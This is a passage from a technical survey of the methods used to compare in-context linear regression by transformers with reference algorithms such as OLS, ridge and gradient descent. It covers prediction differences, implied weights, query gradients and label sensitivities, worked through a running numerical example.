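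The study still identifies only the best penalty among those tried, and its plots show only relative closeness, with brightness proportional to the inverse of the average SPD. The right penalty could be the closest match in every case even if the network's predictions always stayed some distance from ridge. The comparison also assumes that all directions of the weight vector have the same prior variance. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the Bayes-optimal predictor for Gaussian weights with covariance Σ as ridge with the matrix σ²Σ⁻¹ in place of λI. If the prior variances differ, a perfectly Bayesian learner would therefore show a gap from single-λ ridge at every penalty.

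Later accounts sometimes claim more for these results than SPD can support. The 2026 review *Context-Adaptive Inference* cites Akyürek and colleagues for the claim that transformers can learn to implement the ridge estimator. This claim is fair in the weaker sense of "implement", but the noise study provides no evidence about the steps inside the network.

### The depth study

For the third experiment Akyürek and colleagues went back to noiseless labels and trained networks with 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers. At each depth they kept the best setting of hidden size, number of heads and learning rate. Averaged over the underdetermined region, the results fell into three groups:

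- networks with one layer were nearest to one step of gradient descent;
- networks with two to four layers were nearest to ridge regression;
- networks with eight or more layers were nearest to OLS.

They call these groups algorithmic phases and say that the one-layer networks were "not well-approximated in an absolute sense" by the gradient step. They are less careful in their abstract, where they list gradient descent among the predictors that trained learners "closely match".

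Some candidate is always nearest to the learner, so being nearest is weak evidence of agreement. In the running example, a learner that ignores the context and always predicts zero has an SPD of 1.36 from one gradient step of size 0.2, 2.60 from ridge with λ = 1, and 5.00 from OLS. It is nearest to gradient descent only because one small step from zero leaves the weights too small. Any learner that badly underestimates the weights will tend to be nearest to gradient descent too.

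Akyürek and colleagues' list of candidates also lacked the methods that later work found in one-layer networks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* studied a single attention layer with softmax, which turns similarity scores into weights that sum to 1. With one head, the trained layer is a kernel regressor. It predicts a constant multiple of a weighted average of the context labels, giving more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the query. With two or more heads, the layer approximates a "debiased" gradient step, which first subtracts the average context input from every input.

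The plain and debiased steps are hard to tell apart in long contexts. When the labels have no noise and both use the same step size, their SPD as a share of the label variance is the squared step size times (d + 2)/n². In that paper's main setting, with five dimensions and 40 examples, this is less than half a percent, and the two methods have the same error curve. With four examples in eight dimensions, the setting of the depth study, it is about 6%. With one example, subtracting the average leaves an input of zero, so the debiased step predicts zero for every query and the difference is the plain step's entire prediction. These results come from a simpler network than Akyürek and colleagues', without the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, so they only suggest candidates for the one-layer case.

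Other work also suggests that the match will be poor at one layer. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) found that a single softmax attention layer could not match the accuracy of gradient descent, and that adding a second head helped greatly but did not close the gap. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that a trained softmax layer approaches the performance of linear attention, which can carry out a gradient step exactly, when prompts are long enough. The depth study averages over contexts of fewer than eight examples, so this result guarantees little there.

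The match with ridge at two to four layers has a different weakness. The candidates included one step of gradient descent but not two or three, and a few steps of gradient descent closely resemble ridge regression. Both recover the directions with large eigenvalues first and shrink the rest. *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* (2025) proves a version of this resemblance for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Gradient flow stopped at time t has an error at most a small constant times that of ridge with 1/t added to the penalty.

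The running example shows how this affects the labels. Suppose each layer of a learner takes one gradient step of size 0.2, and the candidates are one such step, ridge with λ = 1, and OLS.

| Steps taken by the learner | Weights | SPD from one step | SPD from ridge | SPD from OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| 2 | (1.48, 0.88) | 0.31 | 0.013 | 0.28 |
| 3 | (1.712, 1.008) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

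The learner would pass through all three phases while running the same algorithm. With the penalty tuned to about 0.8, the SPD between ridge and two gradient steps falls to 0.0015, a gap too small to detect in any realistic experiment. A gradual change can thus look like a switch between algorithms, because the nearest candidate has to change at some point.

None of this proves that the transformers with two to four layers were taking gradient steps, but a result on hidden size fits that reading. Akyürek and colleagues found that a hidden size of 16 was enough for ridge-like predictions when the problem's dimension, d, was eight, and 32 was enough when d was 16. Their construction for ridge needs a width that grows with d², and they suggest that the networks found a more efficient method. Their construction for gradient descent needs a width that grows linearly with d, and the hidden size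 that was enough also doubled when d doubled. They acknowledge that two values of d are too few to establish a trend.

The match with OLS in the deepest networks is better supported, because the noiseless study reports the size of the difference from OLS for 16 layers, which is less than 0.01 at almost every length. An appendix uses a weaker test to find how large a network must be to reach the OLS phase. It counts a network as in that phase if its SPD is lower from OLS than from ridge with λ = 0.1. Those two references differ by less than 0.003 at up to four examples, so a network far from both could pass.

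How much depth matters also depends on context length. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) analysed a deep linear-attention model. They found that when the inputs have the same variance in every direction, as in the depth study, extra layers help only if the context is limited. An average dominated by very long contexts might therefore show no phases.

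A better version of the depth study would add methods with several gradient steps or several Newton iterations to the candidates, tune each candidate's step size or penalty at every depth, and report the best candidate's SPD as a share of the label variance. Fu and colleagues included many-step methods but compared residuals. It would also help to report the SPD between two networks of the same design trained from different random starting weights. If the SPD between a reference and a network is no larger than this, the match is as close as training allows.

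### Large gaps that the mean conceals

A normalised SPD of 0.01 can mean that the learner and the reference differ by 10% of the labels' standard deviation on every prompt. It can also mean that they agree exactly on 99% of prompts and differ by a full standard deviation on the rest. A researcher would want to know if the second is true, because the learner then does something different from the reference in special cases.

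OLS and ridge differ much more in some contexts than in others. With seven examples in eight dimensions, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of S follows an exponential distribution with mean 2/7. In about half of all contexts, this eigenvalue is above 0.2, and ridge with λ = 0.1 shrinks the OLS weight in the corresponding direction by less than a third. In about 3% of contexts, it is below 0.01, and ridge shrinks that weight by more than 90%. A few contexts therefore account for much of the average difference between the two methods.

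Noise makes the problem much worse. *Finite Sample Analysis and Bounds of Generalization Error of Gradient Descent* notes that in the underdetermined region the part of the OLS error caused by noise grows with the number of examples. For standard Gaussian inputs the noise part, divided by d, is

σ²n / (d(d − n − 1))

In eight dimensions that is 0.17σ² at four examples and 0.75σ² at six. At seven the denominator is zero. The expected error is infinite at seven, eight and nine examples because dividing by a near-zero eigenvalue magnifies the noise without limit. The true SPD between OLS and any learner with finite error is therefore infinite too. A simulation always gives a finite estimate, but the estimate depends on the worst few contexts in the sample and does not converge as the sample grows. Ridge avoids this because the penalty keeps s + λ away from zero.

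Quantiles do not have this problem. At each number of examples, a researcher can report the median squared gap and its 90th and 99th percentiles beside the mean. As a benchmark, for two linear predictors, one fixed context and standard Gaussian queries, the gap is Gaussian, so the median squared gap is 0.45 times the mean and the 99th percentile is 6.6 times the mean. For OLS and ridge in the running example, the mean is 0.40, so the median is 0.18 and the 99th percentile is 2.65. If the 99th percentile over many contexts is much more than 6.6 times the mean, some contexts produce far larger gaps than others. The researcher can then examine those contexts, starting with the smallest eigenvalue of S.

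## Comparing implied weight vectors

SPD is a single number for each context length, so it does not show whether a learner relies on the wrong inputs, relies too weakly on the right ones, or does not follow a linear rule at all. Weight vectors can separate these cases, but a transformer may not store one in readable form. Researchers infer the weight vector from how the predictions change with the query while the context stays fixed.

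### Fitting a linear model to the predictions

The method of Akyürek and colleagues needs only the learner's predictions. For one context, the researcher

1. draws T new queries;
2. runs the learner on the same context with each query in turn and records its prediction;
3. fits OLS to the T pairs of query and prediction.

With the queries as the rows of a matrix Q and the predictions in a vector f, the implied weight vector is

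ŵ = (QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀf

The fit does not use the queries' true labels. For a reference that has its own weights, such as ridge, Akyürek and colleagues use those weights directly. Fu and colleagues use the same fit, with T much larger than d and queries drawn from the same distribution as the context inputs.

If the learner is linear in the query, d linearly independent queries determine ŵ exactly. In the running example, a linear learner that predicts 1.4 for the query (1, 0) and 0.8 for (0, 1) must have the ridge weights (1.4, 0.8). Querying (1, 1) then tests the linearity assumption, because a linear learner should predict 2.2.

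For a nonlinear learner, the fit gives the closest linear predictor. Write a and b for the two coordinates of the query, and take a learner that follows OLS for small a but bends away from it for large a:

f(a, b) = 2a + b − 0.1a³

For standard Gaussian queries, the best linear approximation to a³ is 3a, so the implied weight vector is (1.7, 1). The curvature also makes the fit depend on which queries the researcher draws. With 100 queries, the fitted vector has an average squared error of about 0.005, which is small compared with the squared distance of 0.09 between (1.7, 1) and the OLS weights. The error would matter if those two vectors were closer.

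### Taking the query gradient

Garg and colleagues instead differentiate the prediction with respect to the query. This gives the query gradient, a vector of d numbers containing the slope of the prediction in each input direction. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas the fit needs at least d predictions. However, the backward pass requires access to the network's internals. Without that access, the gradient has to be approximated numerically from predictions at slightly shifted queries.

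A linear learner's gradient equals ŵ at every query. The gradient of the curved learner above is (2 − 0.3a², 1), which is (2, 1) at a = 0, (1.7, 1) at a = 1 and (0.8, 1) at a = 2. A researcher who tested it only at a = 0 would find perfect agreement with OLS, but the cosine between the gradient and the OLS weights falls to 0.91 at a = 2.

The fit therefore describes the learner over the whole range of queries, while the gradient describes it near a single query. If the queries are Gaussian with mean zero and the predictions change smoothly, Stein's lemma implies that the average of the query gradient over all queries equals ŵ. In the example, a² averages 1, so the gradient averages (1.7, 1). For other distributions, the fit is a weighted average of slopes. If each input is uniform between −1 and 1, slopes near the middle of the range get more weight.

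Averaging the gradients first and then comparing is different from comparing at each query and averaging the results. Consider a learner that adds a small, fast ripple to OLS:

f(a, b) = 2a + b + 0.1 sin(20a)

This learner's predictions are always within 0.1 of the OLS predictions, its SPD from OLS is about 0.005, and its implied weight vector is (2, 1) to many decimal places. But the first entry of its gradient varies between 0 and 4, and the squared distance between its gradient and the OLS weights averages 2.0, so the learner looks worse than a single gradient step by the gradient measure.

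If two algorithms' gradients agree closely at typical standard Gaussian queries, their predictions can differ only by a nearly constant amount. This follows from the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of the gap between the predictions by the average squared distance between the gradients.

Such a constant can be large. As the previous section described, one head of softmax attention trained on regression predicts a multiple of a weighted average of the context labels. If the multiple is 1 and each example has weight proportional to the exponential of its dot product with the query, the prediction in the running example is

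f(a, b) = 2 + 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ)

The average prediction is 2.5, the mean of the two labels, but neither method of extracting weights detects this offset. The offset doesn't change the gradient, and it averages out in a fit without an intercept because the queries have mean zero. The implied weights are about (0, 0.21).

Some algorithms have no useful gradient. A nearest-neighbour prediction is constant except where it jumps from one label to another as the query moves, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. In the running example, it is 2 when b is below 0.5 and 3 when b is above. A fit gives the weights (0, 0.35), which at least show that the prediction rises with b. Akyürek and colleagues included nearest-neighbour methods among their references, so the fit was the better choice for them.

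### Distance and direction

Researchers can compare the two algorithms' weight vectors by distance or by angle. Akyürek and colleagues average the squared distance between the vectors and call this the implicit linear weight difference. Fu and colleagues average the cosine of the angle between them (the weight cosine) and call this the similarity of induced weights.

The next table compares several predictors with OLS on the running example. The OLS weights there equal the true weights, (2, 1), which have squared length 5.

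| Predictor | Weights | Squared distance from OLS | Weight cosine with OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (1.4, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.998 |
| Mirror learner | (2.6, 1.2) | 0.40 | 0.9995 |
| Three gradient steps, size 0.2 | (1.712, 1.008) | 0.08 | 0.998 |
| One gradient step, size 0.2 | (1.0, 0.6) | 1.16 | 0.997 |
| One gradient step, size 0.02 | (0.1, 0.06) | 4.49 | 0.997 |
| OLS on the first example only | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.894 |

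After one gradient step of size 0.2, the weight vector has a cosine of 0.997 with the OLS vector, but the squared distance between them is 1.16, almost a quarter of the true vector's squared length. After three steps, that distance is 14 times smaller, but the cosine has hardly changed. The two measures can also rank predictors differently. The predictor that ignores the second example is closer to OLS than the single gradient step, but its cosine is much lower.

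For two vectors u and v with cosine c, the squared distance splits into a part for length and a part for direction:

‖u − v‖² = (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)² + 2‖u‖‖v‖(1 − c)

When the single step of size 0.2 is compared with OLS, the first part is 1.14 and the second is 0.02, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from a difference in length. For the predictor that ignores the second example, the two parts are 0.06 and 0.94.

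In a footnote, Fu and colleagues say they prefer the cosine because errors usually have small magnitudes and the directions of the implied weights are meaningful. They add that distance leads to the same observations in their experiments. The first reason is weak, because dividing the squared distance by the squared length of the reference vector would put small values on a readable scale. The second reason is stronger, because ridge, gradient descent and Newton's method differ in how fast they recover each direction of w, and this affects the direction of the weight vector as well as its length.

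But the cosine does not measure overall shrinkage, which is often the main difference between two regression methods. A learner that always predicted a thousandth of the OLS answer would have a weight cosine of 1 with OLS. For a single gradient step from zero, the cosine also does not depend on the step size, since the weights are ηXᵀy and η changes only their length. Rescaling the other vector to fit the reference as closely as possible leaves a squared distance of 1 − c² times the reference's squared length. In the running example, c = 0.997, so this share is 0.6%, which a gradient step of size 0.38 would achieve. The cosine therefore measures how well one gradient step could match OLS with its step size tuned for this context.

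A cosine also needs a baseline. The directions of two random vectors have a typical cosine of about ±0.71 in two dimensions and ±0.22 in 20, so a high score means more in higher dimensions. One gradient step provides a more demanding baseline. With a single example, every method that keeps the weights in the span of the context inputs gives a multiple of x₁, so the step's cosine with OLS is exactly 1. For n examples in d dimensions with standard Gaussian inputs, the averages used for error curves in section 2 give an approximate cosine of

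√(d/(n + d + 1)) for n < d, and √(n/(n + d + 1)) from n = d onwards

In the setup of Fu and colleagues, with d = 20 and contexts of up to 40 examples, this falls to 0.70 at 20 examples and rises again to 0.81 at 40. The average over all lengths is about 0.79, whatever the step size. (The formula divides averages instead of averaging the ratio, so it is rough for short contexts.)

Fu and colleagues give each context length equal weight, which prevents early prompts from dominating as they do in the residual cosine. The measure still penalizes errors on long contexts only slightly. The learner from section 2 matches OLS up to 19 examples and has a squared error of 1 on every longer context. If it is linear and its weight errors are orthogonal to the true vector, whose average squared length is 20, its cosine with OLS on those longer contexts is about √(20/21), or 0.976. Its average score is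 then 0.99, higher than its residual cosine of 0.95.

The same squared distance is a larger relative error when the context is short, because the OLS vector is shorter. In the noiseless study of Akyürek and colleagues, the squared weight distance between the transformer and OLS, divided by d, was below 0.01 for almost every number of examples, and so was the SPD. A weight distance of 0.01 on this scale amounts to 1% of the average squared length of the true weights, but 8% of the average squared length of the OLS weights when there is one example.

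### How squared prediction difference splits

Predictions and implied weights are not independent sources of evidence. For a fixed context, let f(x) be the learner's prediction and v the weights of a linear reference. Split the learner into its best linear fit and a remainder:

f(x) = ŵ·x + r(x)

The gap between the two predictions is then

f(x) − v·x = Δw·x + r(x), with Δw = ŵ − v

Squaring this and averaging over queries gives

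SPD = ΔwᵀΣΔw + E[r(x)²] + 2Δwᵀ E[x r(x)]

where Σ = E[xxᵀ] is the queries' second-moment matrix, which equals their covariance when they have mean zero. The last term vanishes because ŵ is a least-squares fit. If x r(x) had a nonzero average, changing ŵ slightly in that direction would improve the fit. Hence

SPD = ΔwᵀΣΔw + E[r(x)²]

The first term is the disagreement about weights, and the second is the mean square of the learner's nonlinear part, including any constant offset. Averaging both sides over contexts gives the SPD of the previous section. This result holds only if the fit uses enough queries, drawn from the same distribution as those used for SPD.

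For the curved learner, Δw from OLS is (−0.3, 0), which contributes 0.09 to the SPD of 0.15. The nonlinear part contributes the other 0.06. For the single-head attention example, Δw contributes 4.63 and the nonlinear part contributes 6.25, nearly all of which comes from the offset.

When Σ is the identity, ΔwᵀΣΔw is the squared weight distance. If the learner is also linear in the query, SPD equals this squared distance, so reporting both adds no information. If the learner is nonlinear, its nonlinear part adds the same amount to its SPD from every linear reference, so at each context length the two measures must still rank OLS, ridge and gradient descent in the same order, apart from sampling error. Akyürek and colleagues used inputs with identity covariance, which is why their weight comparison ranked the linear references in the same order as SPD.

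The comparison with nearest neighbours is less constrained because that reference also has a nonlinear part. The second term in the formula is then the mean squared difference between the two nonlinear parts, so two algorithms with identical implied weights can still make very different predictions.

The weight comparison also makes it possible to measure how far the transformer is from linear in the query, as the difference between the two values for the same linear reference. The normalised SPD from OLS is below 0.01 at almost every length, so the normalised nonlinear part is too. The transformer's predictions at those lengths are therefore close to linear, at least over the queries tested. Weights alone don't show this, so a study that reports only weights should also report how much of the variance in the predictions the linear fit explains, which is 98.5% for the curved learner.

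### When inputs vary more in some directions than in others

If Σ is not the identity, SPD and weight distance count errors differently. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues set ten of the input covariance's 20 eigenvalues to 100 and the other ten to 1, and chose the axes at random for each sequence. An error along a direction with eigenvalue 1 adds 1/100 as much to SPD as an error of the same size along a direction with eigenvalue 100, but both add equally to weight distance.

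Suppose that a learner recovers the strong directions perfectly and ignores the weak ones. With at least 20 examples and no noise, OLS recovers all of w, and each coordinate of w has variance 1. The comparison then gives

- an average SPD of 10, which is 1% of the label variance of 1,010;
- an average squared weight distance of 10, which is half of the squared length of w;
- a weight cosine of about 0.71.

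This learner looks almost the same as OLS by SPD, but it is missing half of the answer by either weight measure. In training on squared error, a weight error in a weak direction adds 100 times less to the loss than an equal error in a strong direction, so a low SPD would be expected even from a network that never learned to use the weak directions. A researcher therefore needs to examine those directions specifically to tell whether the network carries out an algorithm that corrects for unequal variances, as Newton's method does.

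The weight cosine can also count each direction as much as SPD does, if we replace the dot product u·v with uᵀΣv and the squared lengths with uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv. For queries with mean zero, this version equals the correlation between the two linear predictors' outputs, which is about 0.995 for this learner. Reporting both versions, or a separate squared weight error for each group of eigenvalues, would show which directions the predictors disagree in.

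Weights in weak directions are also harder to estimate. If a learner's nonlinear part behaves like independent noise, the variance of the fitted weight along an eigenvector of Σ is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue. With eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the fit needs 100 times as many queries to estimate the weight in the weak direction as precisely as the weight in the strong direction. With too few queries, scatter in the fitted weights could be mistaken for a failure of the network.

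### The gradient test on a full transformer

Garg and colleagues checked what function their transformer computes from a given context by taking the gradient of its output with respect to the query. For each context length, they computed the cosine of this gradient with the true w and with the projection of w onto the span of the context inputs (the minimum-norm OLS weights), then averaged each cosine over 1,280 random prompts.

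The gradient aligned almost perfectly with the projected w at every context length. From 20 examples onwards, the projected w equals the true w, so the gradient aligned almost perfectly with both. With k < 20 examples, the cosine between the projected w and the true w is roughly √(k/20), or 0.71 at ten examples. The gradient's close match with the projection with fewer than 20 examples shows that the transformer followed the directions present in the context and added little outside them.

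The test rules out a single gradient step of any size, since the formula above gives a cosine of only about 0.80 between such a step and OLS at ten examples and 0.81 at 40. It does not rule out ridge regression with a small penalty. Because it ignores length, it also cannot detect whether the transformer shrinks every prediction by the same factor, but the transformer's low squared error on the same problems is evidence against such shrinkage.

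Garg and colleagues describe the result as local correctness. To cover a wider range of queries, they also plotted the transformer's predictions as the query moved along a random direction, for three random prompts. The predictions stayed close to the straight line given by the true or projected weights as long as the query was not much further from the origin than a typical training input. In 20 dimensions, about 99% of standard Gaussian inputs have lengths between 2.7 and 6.3. A gradient measured at typical queries therefore describes the transformer's behavior around those lengths, and is weak evidence about its behavior on much longer queries.

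### One layer of linear attention

The most detailed alignment study used a much simpler network. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* trained a single layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax, on noiseless problems with ten input dimensions and ten examples. The inputs were uniform between −1 and 1 and the true weights were standard Gaussian. The reference was one gradient step from zero, with a step size chosen to minimise the loss on 10,000 problems. On 10,000 validation problems, the paper then averaged three measures:

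- the prediction distance, or absolute gap between the two predictions;
- the cosine between the two query gradients;
- the distance between the two query gradients.

All three showed excellent agreement over a wide range of training settings, with a cosine close to 1. According to the paper, we should not expect an exact match, because the layer may have an implicit starting weight vector that an outside observer cannot read.

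This network's prediction is linear in the query, so its gradient with respect to the query equals its implied weight vector at every query. The prediction distance and the gradient distance therefore measure nearly the same thing. Inputs that are uniform between −1 and 1 have a variance of one third in each direction, so the mean squared prediction gap is exactly one third of the mean squared gradient distance. Without the squares, the relation is approximate, and the average prediction gap is about half the gradient distance.

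The cosine measures only whether the directions agree. A score of 1 means that the layer's weights are a positive multiple of Xᵀy, the direction of every gradient step from zero. The gradient distance also tests whether that multiple is the tuned step size. The direction and the step size must both match to support the claim that the layer matches one particular gradient step. The cosine also separates the gradient step from OLS well, since the cosine between those two is about 0.71 on these problems, by a calculation like the one for Gaussian inputs.

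Close agreement was still likely in advance. Fu and colleagues cite a later proof that one gradient step is a global minimum of the training loss for a single layer of linear attention, so successful training should produce a model close to that solution. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* warns that the underlying algorithms could differ despite the close match, and adds other tests, including one that interpolates between the trained and constructed network weights.

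Agreement was weaker in networks closer to standard transformers. Deeper linear-attention networks aligned less well with plain gradient descent. Adding layer normalisation or a softmax also reduced alignment, but a second softmax head greatly improved both alignment and accuracy. According to the paper, softmax weights are roughly a constant plus the dot products that a gradient step needs, and the constant adds an error to the prediction. A second head can cancel this error by subtraction.

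The single-head example above shows that error. For small b, its prediction is approximately 2.5 + b/4, where 2.5 is the average label. The query gradient does not depend on this offset, so a study of softmax attention that reported only gradient measures could miss an error that the prediction distance would detect.

The paper also applied the three measures to a nonlinear task, where each prompt contained ten points from a sine wave with random amplitude and phase. An ordinary neural network layer transformed each example before linear attention acted on it. The reference was a network whose final layer took one gradient step on the context. The measures again showed strong alignment, but the paper notes that in this task they capture only the first two terms of a Taylor expansion, the value and the slope at each query.

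A linear fit would have been little use on this task. The inputs ran from −5 to 5, and the best line through the origin for sin(x) over that range has a slope of −0.06, whereas the slope of sin(x) at zero is 1. The line explains about 5% of the variance, so almost all of any SPD would fall into the nonlinear part. Comparing values and slopes at many queries is a much better test of whether two such functions agree.

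### Classification and softmax attention

*Softmax ≥ Linear* extends the three measures to classification. In its main setup, each prompt holds 100 examples from five classes. Each input is a point on the unit sphere in five dimensions, and its class is that of the nearest of five hidden class vectors. The network outputs a probability for each class, so each query has one gradient per class. The paper averages the gradient cosine and the gradient distance over the classes, and averages all three measures over 100 contexts.

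The reference depends on the type of attention. For one layer of linear attention, it is a single gradient step on the usual logarithmic loss, with a tuned step size. For softmax attention, it gives each example a weight that grows exponentially with the dot product between its input and the query, and divides by the sum of these weights. The paper interprets this as a gradient step in a space of nonlinear features, with a step size that depends on the context and the query. A grid search sets two constants, which control how quickly the weights fall off with distance and the overall scale.

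With five dimensions, both networks closely matched their references. For linear attention, the cosine converged to 1 during training, and the match also held in two, three and ten dimensions. Softmax attention differed slightly from its reference in ten dimensions. The paper reports no gradient measures for softmax attention in two dimensions because the gradients were numerically unstable.

The paper attributes the instability to saturated attention, where nearly all the weight goes to a few examples. The prediction then resembles that of a nearest-neighbour method, which is flat over most of the input space with steep changes between the flat regions. The gradient at a single query is therefore either close to zero or very large, and neither value describes the learner's behaviour at other queries.

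A milder form of the problem affects every classifier that outputs probabilities. With two classes, the gradient of the predicted probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The gradient distance therefore shrinks when both algorithms predict probabilities near 0 or 1, even if the gradients of their log-odds are very different. Taking gradients of the log-odds instead would remove this factor. For linear attention, the gradient would also be a weight vector again, because the log-odds between any two classes are linear in the query.

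The paper suggests that the small mismatch in ten dimensions arose because the constants implied by the network's weights had not finished converging. The two gradient measures could help check this. In a two-class problem, changing only the overall scale constant changes the gradient's length but not its direction. If that constant alone were the cause, the gradient distance would be above zero while the cosine stayed at 1. A lower cosine would suggest that the other constant was off, or that the network was using a method the reference does not describe.

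## Comparing responses to changed context examples

The query gradient describes how a prediction changes with the query while the context stays fixed. The opposite test is to keep the query fixed, change one label or input in the context, and compare how the learner's and the reference algorithm's predictions change. This test can distinguish algorithms that agree on every training prompt, because they may reach the same prediction by relying on different examples.

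### Label sensitivities

The label sensitivity of example i is the derivative of the prediction with respect to yᵢ. Write x_q for the query. Ridge regression predicts x_qᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, and Xᵀy is the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the context, so its sensitivities are

sᵢ = x_qᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ

Setting λ to zero gives OLS, with the pseudo-inverse for short contexts. One gradient step of size η from zero predicts η times the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q), which gives

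sᵢ = η x_qᵀxᵢ

A step from nonzero starting weights has the same sensitivities, so any implicit starting weights in the network do not affect the comparison.

In the running example, the query (0, 1) gives these values:

| Algorithm | Sensitivity to y₁ | Sensitivity to y₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| One gradient step, size 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

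OLS subtracts the first label from the second because the two inputs differ only in their second coordinate. The gradient step ignores the first example because its input is orthogonal to the query. The cosine between the two algorithms' sensitivity vectors is 0.71, whereas their weight cosine is 0.997.

The weight cosine is so high because these particular labels make Xᵀy, which is (5, 3), point almost exactly along the direction that S stretches most. Along that direction, a gradient step differs from OLS only in length. If y₂ is 1 instead of 3, the OLS weights become (2, −1), the step's weights become (0.6, 0.2), and the weight cosine falls to 0.71. Sensitivities do not depend on the prompt's labels. For standard Gaussian inputs, pooled over queries, the sensitivity cosine between OLS and a gradient step is about √((n − d − 1)/n) once n exceeds d + 1. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions,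 that is 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the weight cosine.

Several gradient steps and Iterative Newton also have sensitivities that do not depend on the labels, since each method multiplies Xᵀy by a matrix built only from the inputs. A learner whose sensitivities change with the labels therefore differs from all of these algorithms. A quick check is to multiply each sensitivity by its label and add the results. For any of these methods, started from zero, the total equals the prediction (−2 + 3 = 1 for OLS). A learner can pass this check without being linear, for example by outputting the median label.

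Constant sensitivities do not prove that a learner does regression either. The sensitivities of the single softmax head from the previous section are its attention weights, which are 0.27 and 0.73 in the example. These weights are never negative, so the head cannot reproduce the OLS sensitivity of −1.

### Responses that training leaves open

Suppose we add a third pair, x₃ = (0, 1) with y₃ = 1, to the running example. For the query (0, 1), the OLS sensitivities are now (−1/3, 1/3, 2/3). A learner that ignores the third example has sensitivities (−1, 1, 0), and one that copies the third label has (0, 0, 1). All three methods predict 1, and they agree whenever some weight vector fits all three labels exactly. Raising y₁ by 1 changes their predictions by −1/3, −1 and 0, respectively, which distinguishes the three methods.

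However, when labels are noiseless and there are more examples than dimensions, no weight vector could have produced the altered prompt. Such prompts don't occur in training, so a network can differ from OLS on them and still match it perfectly on the training distribution. The test is more informative for networks trained with label noise, because any set of labels can then occur. A network near the minimum loss must come close to the ridge predictions for typical labels, so its responses to label changes about as large as the noise should also be close to those of ridge.

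### When the right response depends on the labels

Ridge has constant sensitivities because of its Gaussian assumptions. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² but the weights can have any prior distribution, differentiating the Bayes-optimal prediction gives

sᵢ = Cov(w·x_q, w·xᵢ) / σ²

where the covariance is over the weight vectors that remain plausible given the context. With a Gaussian prior, the covariance of w is σ²(S + λI)⁻¹, which does not involve the labels, and the ridge formula follows.

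Raventós and colleagues compared ridge with the average over a finite pool of training tasks, whose sensitivities are not constant. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that this average approaches ridge as the pool grows. If the pool holds only (2, 1) and (2, −1), equally likely beforehand, and σ² = 1, the sensitivity of the pool average to y₂ is 0.42 for the running context and the query (0, 1). It rises to 1 if y₂ is 2, because both vectors then fit equally well, and falls to 0.01 if y₂ is 5, because the context then leaves little doubt about which vector is right.

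The noise distribution matters in the same way. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) describes regression with normal errors as a standard example of a method that outliers can mislead. It describes Student-t errors, which allow occasional large values, as the preferred Bayesian remedy. A network trained on data with Student-t errors should respond less to a label the further that label is from the rest.

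*Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) offers tentative evidence of this behaviour. It added noise to a few outlier labels in 20-dimensional prompts and found that a trained transformer was more stable than the baseline methods, particularly when the noise was large. But ridge with a larger penalty can also be more stable under outliers, even though its sensitivity to each label is constant. Plotting the prediction against the value of a single label would distinguish the two explanations, since ridge gives a straight line at any penalty and a robust method gives a curve that flattens.

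### Changing an input

Inputs enter ridge regression through the inverse as well as through Xᵀy, so the response has two parts. Let eᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ be the part of label i that the fitted weights do not explain. Then the derivative of the prediction with respect to xᵢ is

eᵢ(S + λI)⁻¹x_q − sᵢw

For one gradient step, the derivative of the query prediction with respect to xᵢ is ηyᵢx_q. For OLS, when the fit to the context is exact and S is invertible, the derivative is −sᵢw, where sᵢ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to yᵢ. Moving xᵢ by a small δ therefore has the same effect as lowering yᵢ by w·δ.

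In the running example with the query (0, 1), the derivative with respect to x₂ is (−2, −1) for OLS, (−0.72, 0.16) for ridge and (0, 0.6) for the gradient step. A small increase in the second coordinate of x₂ therefore lowers the OLS prediction and raises the other two. Larger changes give the following predictions:

| Second coordinate of x₂ | OLS | Ridge, λ = 1 | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
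| 0.1 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.3 |
| 1 (original) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.2 |

The gradient step's prediction changes linearly with the coordinate, but the OLS prediction does not, because reducing the coordinate makes the two inputs nearly parallel, and fitting the gap between their labels then requires a large second weight. At a coordinate of 0.1, OLS predicts 10, while extrapolating linearly from its derivative at the original prompt gives 1.9.

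Derivatives can also exaggerate a disagreement, as the query gradient did for the learner with a small, fast ripple. Reporting responses to changes of a stated size is therefore better than reporting derivatives alone.

Very large changes to the context inputs provide a further test. At zero weights, the ridge objective equals ‖y‖² for any inputs, so the norm of the ridge weights is at most ‖y‖/√λ, or 3.6 in the example. Changing only the context inputs therefore cannot push a ridge prediction past a fixed limit, but the prediction from a gradient step has no such limit.

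### Removing and reordering examples

Deleting an example answers a different question from changing its label. For ridge, deleting example i lowers the prediction by

sᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), with hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹xᵢ

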